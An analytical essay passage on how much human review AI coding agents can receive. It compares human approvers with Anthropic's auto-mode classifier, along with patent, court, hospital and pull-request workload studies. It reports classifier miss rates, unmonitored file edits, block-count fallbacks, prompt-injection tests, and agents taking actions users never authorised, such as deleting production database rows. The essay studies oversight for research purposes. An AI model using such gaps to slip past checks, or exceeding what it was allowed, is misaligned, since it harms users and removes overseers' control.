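The largest such experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

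The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
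| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that required both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than with the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5 percent of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, instead of 6. So the commands that the classifier misses seem to be harder for people to catch too, and a second check by a person adds less than one would expect from the separate catch rates. A person who saw only a few doubtful actions might do better than these testers, but the experiment didn't test that.

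### What a late review is worth

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

The formula H/h treats reviewer minutes as interchangeable, but this result suggests they aren't. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, and that 10 of 100 requests are dangerous, spread evenly. One reviewer who takes all 100 stops 1.1 of the 10 on average, while two reviewers who take 50 each stop 1.7 in the same total time. A company could therefore stop more dangerous actions by rotating its reviewers, provided that a break restores their attention, which the experiment didn't test either.

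Approved throughput can also rise while safe throughput falls. Suppose that reviewers catch every dangerous command they examine and approve every one they don't, so that the catch rate equals the share of requests they examine. A reviewer who signs off 100 requests in the first hour therefore examines 17 of them. If the same reviewer later signs off 200 an hour and examines 5 percent, approved throughput has doubled and safe throughput has dropped from 17 to 10. The speed-up is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't report how long each decision took.

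The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random or how many testers went beyond 50 prompts. Those who did may have been the quickest to click from the start.

### Whether the comparison is fair

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6 percent figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. A larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like programmers at work. They had no code of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would be harder to catch. The combined effect on someone guarding their own production database is hard to predict.

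Anthropic also leaves out how often testers refused harmless commands. The catch rate means little without this number, because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic sells the product that did best in the comparison. Its advice to keep human review for high-stakes systems makes sense only if the people reviewing those systems are much more careful than the testers were.

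The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly. He points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent, but he worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned tests in which none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would also use no reviewer time.

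The classifier did much worse in independent tests on other material. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, from April 2026, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate well above the 17 percent that Anthropic had reported for an earlier set of real cases, particularly because the classifier didn't monitor some file edits. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks in one test set. The 89 percent therefore applies only to one set of obvious dangers. These tests don't show that people would have done better on the harder material.

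### What the prompt shows

Reviewers can also miss a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out information they need to judge it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices, which the reviewer can learn only from the agent's earlier steps.

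In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers requests of this kind, along with more obvious violations. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged six harmful and six harmless requests. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the action, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The last column of the table is calculated as if every decision took the median time.

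| Interface | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median seconds | Reviews per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 45% | 92% | 16.3 | 221 |
| Exact details | 57% | 90% | 23.4 | 154 |
| Full log | 68% | 88% | 38.6 | 93 |
| Linked evidence | 76% | 86% | 33.2 | 108 |

If 1 percent of requests were harmful, a reviewer with the short description would let through 1.2 harmful actions an hour. A reviewer with linked evidence would let through 0.26, but would handle half as many requests. So a company can raise its ceiling on agent deployment by showing reviewers less, but reviewers will approve a larger share of the harmful requests.

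The two bottom rows are an exception to this trade-off. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with linked evidence than with the full log, and there was no sign that they caught less. Hossain and colleagues can't establish that linking also raises the catch rate, because the interval around their adjusted estimate, a gain of 7.9 percentage points, runs from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7.

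Even with the simplest interface, the volunteers' catch rate was three times that of Anthropic's testers. But half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, and they judged only 12 requests each. The linked statements were always correct in this experiment, but the software that has to produce them detected 89 percent of violations in a separate test.

### Fewer requests

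If long runs of prompts make people careless, asking them less often might help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way to do this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had an automated reviewer, and a third began by setting standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money.

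The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead.

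The group that set rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, which implies that the group that approved each action blocked about 60 percent and the group with automated review about 54 percent. People who approved each action did at least as well as the software, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. But the two experiments used different automated reviewers, and the day was too short for anyone to reach a 50th prompt. Some people may also have welcomed an action they hadn't asked for, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so Yan's result doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless, but it is evidence against the idea that cutting prompts by 40 percent is enough to make them careful.

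### Confident reviewers who miss defects

Someone reviewing finished code has more to examine than someone approving a single command, and defective code may look fine and pass its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

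Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the misses for which they gave a rating. A company therefore can't find its bad reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

Participants rarely missed a defect because they had made no checks of their own. They did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should have been zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

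Tasks in which participants recognised the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. A company that timed reviewers who felt they had checked enough might set h at 5.8 minutes and put the ceiling at about 10 tasks an hour instead of 5 or 6. The real difference is probably smaller, because the longer time includes repairing the defect. Spending more time also didn't guarantee success, because participants had to make the right checks. Success rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, and from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no clear difference.

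A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, it supports Naito's view that reviewers who rarely find errors check less.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where they say that oversight capacity depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have. The study supports the claim about evidence, but it did not vary workload. The paper's own data suggest that useful evidence often exists. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and in 72 percent of them the record contradicted the error before the failure occurred.

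### How much review a system needs

The same passage cites a method for estimating the amount of review, called READY, from the AI company Scale AI. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied it to 16 AI systems that audit patient records. A typical question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The system gives an answer and states its confidence. Answers above a confidence threshold go through, and the rest go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

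reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold using 375 cases and a safety margin of 5 percentage points, then tested it on 375 other cases. A system qualified at a 76 percent target if the lower end of its reliability estimate was at least 76 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent of the first set correctly without human review, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. GPT-5.4 qualified with 39.2 percent of cases going to a person, and Sonnet 5 with 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes, so its answers that skipped review were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4. Reviewers who can handle 120 cases an hour could therefore support 405 audits an hour with Sonnet 5 and 306 with GPT-5.4. Confidence ratings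 that better predict mistakes can thus raise the maximum number of audits by about a third, even if the system is no more accurate and reviews are no faster.

The procedure selected these percentages, which can be higher than a system needs. With 12 percent of cases reviewed, the lower estimate for Sonnet 5 on the second set was already 78.3 percent. The procedure had rejected that threshold because it didn't reach 81 percent, the target plus the margin, on the first set.

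The bigger weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would judge 90 percent of them correctly, then repeated the calculation with other values.

| Assumed success of reviewers | Review with Sonnet 5 | Review with GPT-5.4 | Average over all systems and targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
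| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs 27 points more when reviewers are 80 percent accurate. The difference that makes READY interesting therefore depends partly on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be.

Whether 90 percent is realistic depends on how many wrong answers reviewers correct. Of the 111 test cases that Sonnet 5 sent to review, its own answer was right in about 61. Reviewers who never changed a right answer to a wrong one would have to correct 39 of the other 50, or 78 percent, to reach 90 percent overall. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed only 39 percent of silent defects. If reviewers corrected wrong answers at that rate, about 73 percent of the reviewed cases would end up right. Sonnet 5 would still qualify at its original threshold,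 which requires at least 67.7 percent, but GPT-5.4 would fail because it needs 80.5 percent. Clinicians auditing records may do much better than people checking Python code, but a hospital would have to measure that before relying on either figure.

READY also holds reviewers' success rate constant as their workload increases. If that rate fell from 90 to 85 percent, GPT-5.4 would have to send them 27 percent more cases. If overwork caused the fall, the extra cases would lower the rate further.

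### Catch rates without queues

In these experiments, people stopped between 14 and 76 percent of planted harmful requests. That range makes a single catch rate for "human review" meaningless, so an organisation has to measure its own rate.

None of the experiments varied how many agents shared a reviewer or how many requests were waiting. The 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment measure how much work a tester had already done. A reviewer who has answered many requests may be tired or clicking from habit even when none are waiting. Queueing theory describes a different effect, congestion, in which a backlog gives the reviewer a reason to hurry even early in a shift. Shorter shifts might help with fatigue or habit but would not reduce the backlog.

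To separate the two effects, experimenters could assign request rates at random, plant errors at each rate, and compare reviewers who had answered the same number of requests. A test of Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold would also plant errors at different request rates. With one planted error per session, about 100 sessions at each rate would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent. Testing four rates would take about 400 sessions, fewer than half as many as Anthropic's experiment used.

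## Field studies of human reviewers whose workload rises

Nobody has run that experiment on people who approve agents' actions, but economists have measured what happened when patent offices, courts and hospitals changed their reviewers' workloads for other reasons. These studies cover years of ordinary work, so the doubts about paid testers don't apply to them. However, a reviewer's workload usually changes along with other things, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

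### Patent examiners with fewer hours

An examiner at the US Patent Office reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (the *prior art*) for anything that already discloses the invention, and grants or rejects the application. The work takes 19 hours on average. The office allots hours according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10 to 15 percent. An examiner who rises from grade GS-7 to GS-14 gets about half the time for the same application.

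*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to test whether examiners check less when they have less time. It compared the decisions of about 9,000 examiners before and after promotion, using their pay grades and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields.

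| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after separating out years of experience (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The last column gives the safer estimate. When Frakes and Wasserman followed only examiners who were promoted from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period, the rise was almost the same, at 10.4 points. Overall, the office granted 68 percent of applications.

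Examiners seem to have done less of the slowest work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a specialist would have combined them, which takes longer than any other kind of rejection. Obviousness accounted for 45 percent of the grounds for rejection on average, and its share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, which suggests they searched less.

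The extra patents also appear to be weaker. Many inventors also apply in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. Of the US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, the European and Japanese offices both allowed 44 percent. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents that examiners granted at GS-14 than for those the same examiners granted at GS-7.

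A rough calculation shows how weak the extra patents may be. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of 100 applications, and half of those patents (30) would also be granted by both foreign offices. At GS-14 the examiner grants 70, and 43 percent of those (again about 30) would be granted by both. Almost none of the ten extra patents would then have passed both foreign offices. The foreign figures come only from inventors who applied in all three places, so the true number is probably not zero.

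### Whether time is the cause

Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so Frakes and Wasserman had to rule out other explanations. Supervisors distribute applications more or less at random within groups of 8 to 15 examiners, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive easier ones. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at two features an examiner can't influence: whether the applicant had filed abroad first, and whether it was a large organisation. Neither changed much with promotion.

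Grant rates jump at each promotion and eventually fall while the examiner stays in the grade. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate is more than 5 points below its level on arrival in that grade. This pattern is evidence against the explanations that examiners become lax over the years or that higher pay makes them more generous. In either case, the rate should keep rising between promotions, since salaries also rise then.

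Lighter supervision is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because the last two promotions in the table allow examiners to sign off more of their own decisions. Grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, which bring no such right, but supervisors may informally check trusted examiners less. Frakes and Wasserman argue that a shirking examiner would have no particular reason to drop obviousness rejections. This is unconvincing, because an examiner avoiding work would drop the most laborious part first, just as one short of time would. The fall in grant rates within each grade is better evidence against this explanation, since supervisors would have to relax at every promotion and then become stricter year by year.

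### What halving the hours buys

The patent office sets the review time per application, h, much as a law or a manager sets it for gated actions. Suppose that an examiner in the AI field spends 1,800 hours a year on applications and that grant rates are the same as before.

| | GS-7 | GS-14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications decided | 40 | 77 |
| Rejected | 16 | 23 |
| Granted, would succeed at both foreign offices | 12 | 23 |
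| Granted, would fail at one or both | 12 | 31 |

The examiner decides almost twice as many applications, as expected from H/h. Rejections per application fall by only a quarter, so an examiner with half the time still does well over half the scrutiny. This fits Bartolucci and Vivo's assumption that reviewers find less in each further minute than in the one before. But the number of doubtful patents rises more than two and a half times. Whether the faster review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a doubtful patent does and how long inventors would otherwise wait.

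Frakes and Wasserman describe the same trade-off for the office as a whole. On a fixed budget, more hours per application mean fewer applications decided and a longer backlog. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year, and that savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries. They don't claim to know whether the current hours are the best use of the budget.

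### Judges who open many cases at once

A reviewer can spend the same amount of time on each case but take longer to finish it. Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) studied this among Italian labour judges in *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*. A judge who works on many trials in parallel, which they call *task juggling*, finishes each one later.

Suppose a judge has two cases that each need ten days of work. If the judge finishes the first before opening the second, the cases end on day 10 and day 20, or day 15 on average. If the judge opens both and alternates between them each day, they end on day 19 and day 20, or day 19.5 on average. The judge works 20 days either way, but opening the second case early delays the first by nine days and doesn't finish the second any sooner.

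With more cases the loss grows. Ten such cases end after 55 days on average if the judge takes them one at a time, and after 95.5 days if the judge rotates among all ten. For a judge with a steady stream of cases, a general rule of queues applies:

average time a case stays open = number of open cases / cases finished per day

If a judge finishes one case every ten days, each case stays open for 50 days when the judge has five open at once, and for 200 days when the judge has twenty. A court that counted only finished cases wouldn't notice the difference, because the judge finishes the same number either way.

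Alternating has one advantage when cases differ in length and nobody knows which are short. Suppose a 20-day case comes first and a 2-day case second. A reviewer who takes them in order finishes them on days 20 and 22. A reviewer who switches between them each day finishes the short one on day 4 and the long one still on day 22.

Slow judges accumulate open cases, so simply comparing judges with many and few open cases would make juggling look harmful even if it weren't. In the Italian court system, a lottery assigns cases to judges, so some judges receive more new cases in a given period by chance. Coviello and colleagues explain in an earlier working paper that judges also have to hold the first hearing within 60 days of filing, so they can't leave new cases unopened until the old ones are done. Chance therefore determines part of how many cases a judge has open, and researchers can use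 that part to measure the effect of juggling separately from the judge's own speed.

An unlucky draw also gives a judge more work, which would delay cases even without juggling. The working paper therefore compares how long judges take to complete similar portfolios of cases. Judges took longer if the lottery and the 60-day rule had pushed them to work on more cases at once. The 2015 analysis also compares the same judge at different times, so differences in ability can't explain the result, which makes it some of the best causal evidence on reviewers' workloads.

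Coviello and colleagues found no adverse effect on the share of decisions that the parties appealed, which suggests that quality didn't suffer. Appeals are an imperfect measure, since a losing party may appeal a sound judgment or accept a bad one. Still, the contrast with patents makes sense, because a promoted examiner has fewer hours for each application, while a judge who juggles cases can do as much work on each one as before but finish it later.

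### Physicians with several patients

In hospitals, unlike in the two-case example, a case can progress while nobody is working on it. Suppose a patient in an emergency department needs four 10-minute visits from a physician, with 30 minutes of tests between visits. A physician who sees one patient at a time takes 130 minutes per patient and spends 90 of them waiting. With four patients, the physician can work without a break and discharge one every 40 minutes on average. Adding a fifth makes patients wait longer without increasing the discharge rate. If keeping track of more patients also makes each visit longer, the physician discharges fewer per hour.

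KC (2014), in *Does Multitasking Improve Performance?*, found this pattern in the records of a busy emergency department. As physicians handled more patients at once, the total time they needed to discharge a given number of patients first fell and then rose. More multitasking was associated with better care at low levels, but at high levels physicians detected fewer diagnoses and more patients came back within 24 hours.

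1Cademy's *Hypothesis 2 Results*, a set of reading notes on the study, reports the fewest return visits when physicians handle around four patients at once and the highest throughput at around five. A department that set workloads by throughput alone would therefore give physicians slightly more patients than is best for care. The difference is only one patient, though, and the best number probably varies between physicians. Goizueta Business School's *The effect of multitasking on worker performance* attributes the gains at moderate load to the use of idle time and to mild stress, which can help concentration. It attributes the later losses to interruptions and coordination.

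The study compares the same physician at busier and quieter times, as 1Cademy's *Clinical Context* describes, so it doesn't mistake differences between physicians for effects of workload. But an emergency department's busy periods aren't random, so the causal claim is weaker than the one about judges. Patients may be sicker and laboratories slower when the department is crowded, and physicians have some say in when they take the next patient.

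KC and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, looked at load over longer periods, using records of patient transporters and of heart and chest surgery. Staff sped up when load rose. When load was 10 percent higher, surgery patients' hospital stays were two days shorter, and when it was 20 percent higher, transport trips were 30 seconds shorter. But long periods of high load, or overwork, slowed staff down again. In surgery, a 10 percent increase in overwork was associated with a 2 percent higher likelihood of death.

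In a second study, *An Econometric Analysis of Patient Flows in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* (2012), KC and Terwiesch found that patients left intensive care earlier when the unit was full and were then more likely to return. Early discharge still freed capacity overall for less severely ill patients, but for the most severely ill, the returns used more capacity than early discharge had saved. This is the rework problem from Bartolucci and Vivo's model, in which a shorter h for each case can lower the ceiling if enough cases come back.

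### Rationing at the entrance

arXiv, the largest server for research papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, has tried to limit submissions, whereas patent offices and hospitals mostly adjust how they handle cases after they arrive. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people well above it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

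arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth therefore rose from about 10 percent a year to 40 percent, well above the 10 to 27 percent that Naito assumed in his simulation. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. In the terms of Naito's condition that V × L must stay within C, the cap acts on the volume V.

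The cap may do little to reduce that volume, because it limits how much each person submits but not how many people submit. About 20,200 submitters could send as many papers as arXiv received in September without exceeding it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies only to the person who submits, not every author, so large collaborations can take turns. It also affects few ordinary users. Naito cites research in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. Someone who goes from four papers a year to seven is still far below the cap of 24, but many such authors together can overwhelm the moderators.

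Avasthi (2026) objects on principle that the cap now ties the amount of science that enters the record to moderators' time, when researchers with AI tools can get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi adds that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and that a submitter may have only three active submissions at a time. A company already producing as much as its reviewers can approve would make the same complaint about human approval. But if the cap is too loose to slow submissions much, it can't severely limit science as a whole. It mainly restricts a few very productive submitters, who may be flooding the server or doing unusually good work.

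### Approving an agent's actions

Examiners, judges and physicians spend hours on a case, while someone who approves an agent's action spends seconds or minutes, so the size of the effects doesn't carry over. An examiner whose time falls from 45 hours to 23 can skip part of the search and still read the whole application. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description took about 16 seconds per request. With half that time, they would have little to skip except reading the description.

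The direction of the patent result is more likely to carry over. An examiner can grant a patent with almost no explanation, but has to give grounds for a rejection, and the applicant can answer them. Time pressure therefore makes examiners more likely to grant. Approval prompts are similar, because approving ends the matter, while a reviewer who refuses may have to explain why and then judge the agent's next attempt. If a review takes 2 minutes, an explanation 1 minute and the second attempt another 2, refusing takes 5 minutes instead of 2, which would make a quota harder to meet.

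US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time has to grant it. An approval gate has the advantage that an action waits until someone reviews it. A company can therefore hold h constant and accept delays, provided it doesn't measure reviewers by the length of their queue.

Juggling matters little for a single approval, which a reviewer normally finishes in one sitting, but it matters for an agent's whole task, which may need many approvals. Suppose that each of twenty tasks needs 20 approvals of 2 minutes each, and that agents work for exactly 18 minutes between requests. If a company starts all twenty at once with one reviewer, they all finish after about 13 hours. If it starts ten and holds back the other ten until those are done, the reviewer is just as busy, but the first ten finish after about 7 hours and the rest after about 13. The average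 completion time falls from about 13 hours to 10, with the same total review time.

Ten agents keep this reviewer fully busy, as in the earlier queueing example. The hospital figure of four or five patients depends on how long visits and tests take, so it can't be used to estimate how many agents a person can supervise. But reviewers may show a similar decline beyond some number of agents, because switching between unrelated projects also takes them extra time.

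Agents' requests also resemble one another more than inventions or illnesses do. This makes review times more predictable, which shortens queues and removes most of the advantage that alternating has when cases differ in length. But reviewers are more likely to approve similar requests out of habit. Anthropic's testers showed a decline after 50 prompts, which has no clear counterpart in work where one decision takes several days.

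Companies considering caps have an advantage over arXiv, because they decide how many agents they run. A limit of ten requests an hour per agent would have the same weakness as arXiv's limit, since twice as many agents could make twice as many requests. A total budget of review minutes, like the one Naito proposes, would stay the same however many agents the company added.

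## Usage records from coding agents

The makers of coding agents log how people answer approval requests in ordinary work. In practice many users eliminate the requests, whereas under the fixed-proportions model an agent would stop and wait when it made more requests than its user could review.

### Approvals given in advance

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97 percent. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate. If 1 request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands is better evidence of reflexive approval.

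When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Many of those users probably just want a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But it suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with a series of small ones.

Many users no longer see most permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow interpreters such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as broad, because an agent can put almost any command inside a Python script. If 60 of a user's 100 daily requests run Python, a rule allowing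 Python leaves 40 to review. At the same reading speed, the ceiling on the number of daily requests becomes 2.5 times as high.

People who are short of attention can change the settings to skip review, so some work goes unchecked before review time limits output. It is less clear how much danger this creates, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the unchecked sessions ran in an isolated environment, where a bad command can do little damage.

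### Automated checking as the default

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it began extending this default to most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change.

In the design that Anthropic described in March, file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower model then reasons about whatever the filter flags. On its own, the filter blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the slower model reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, the figures given earlier.

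If people took that second step instead, the four reviewers in the earlier example, who handle 120 requests an hour, could supervise about 1,400 agent actions an hour, because they would see only 8.5 percent of those actions. But they would have to refuse 89 percent of the harmful actions that reached them to match the automated version, and Anthropic's testers refused a far smaller share.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if it is unattended. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty blocks. The user is therefore called back mainly when the agent repeatedly tries actions the classifier blocks. This is a sensible use of the user's limited attention,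 but the user may come back hours into a session knowing little about what the agent has done.

Auto mode also ignores any standing rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. These rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, so if someone returns to manual approval for sensitive work, an old rule may still allow every Python command to run without approval.

### Harm in flagged sessions

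Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions.

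Users chose which mode to work in, so the comparison isn't randomised. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions contain the most dangerous work and would show more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

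The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose monitoring flags 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, which run longer and so contain more to flag. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions. It drew the sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The grader was a model, so it may have missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier did.

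The change of default offers a better test because many Pro, Max and Team users moved to auto mode on a date they didn't choose, while the default for Enterprise customers stayed the same for a time. Anthropic could compare the change in serious harm per session between the two groups.

### Longer runs and more code

Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also reports that among business customers, auto mode users produce about 25 percent more pull requests.

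If approval prompts had been the binding limit, cutting interruptions to a ninth could have raised output up to ninefold. A 25 percent gain in pull requests means each one takes 20 percent less time. Even if fewer interruptions explain the whole saving, prompts had been taking up only about 22 percent of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because keen users are more likely to adopt auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared adopters with their own earlier output or with other people's.

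The limit may have moved to the review of finished code. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. At Google, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the average change needs about 60 minutes of active attention between submission for review and acceptance. At that rate, the three pull requests would need three hours of attention, and the output of four such agents would need twelve. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found that review capacity was the most frequently mentioned problem in its documents, appearing in 35 documents from 24 sources. This count reflects opinion, and many of the documents come from companies with products to sell.

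### The queue for finished code

The most detailed independent records come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The table scales the early 2025 volume to 100 and applies the shares the researchers report.

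| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human review didn't limit output here either. The company let work bypass its human reviewers, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

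Reviews with comments fit the fixed-proportions model much better. Their total rose by two thirds, but the number per reviewer rose by only about 11 percent, while pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If a comment is a fair sign that the reviewer examined the code, safe throughput per reviewer was close to its limit while approved throughput kept rising. Comments are a rough measure, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

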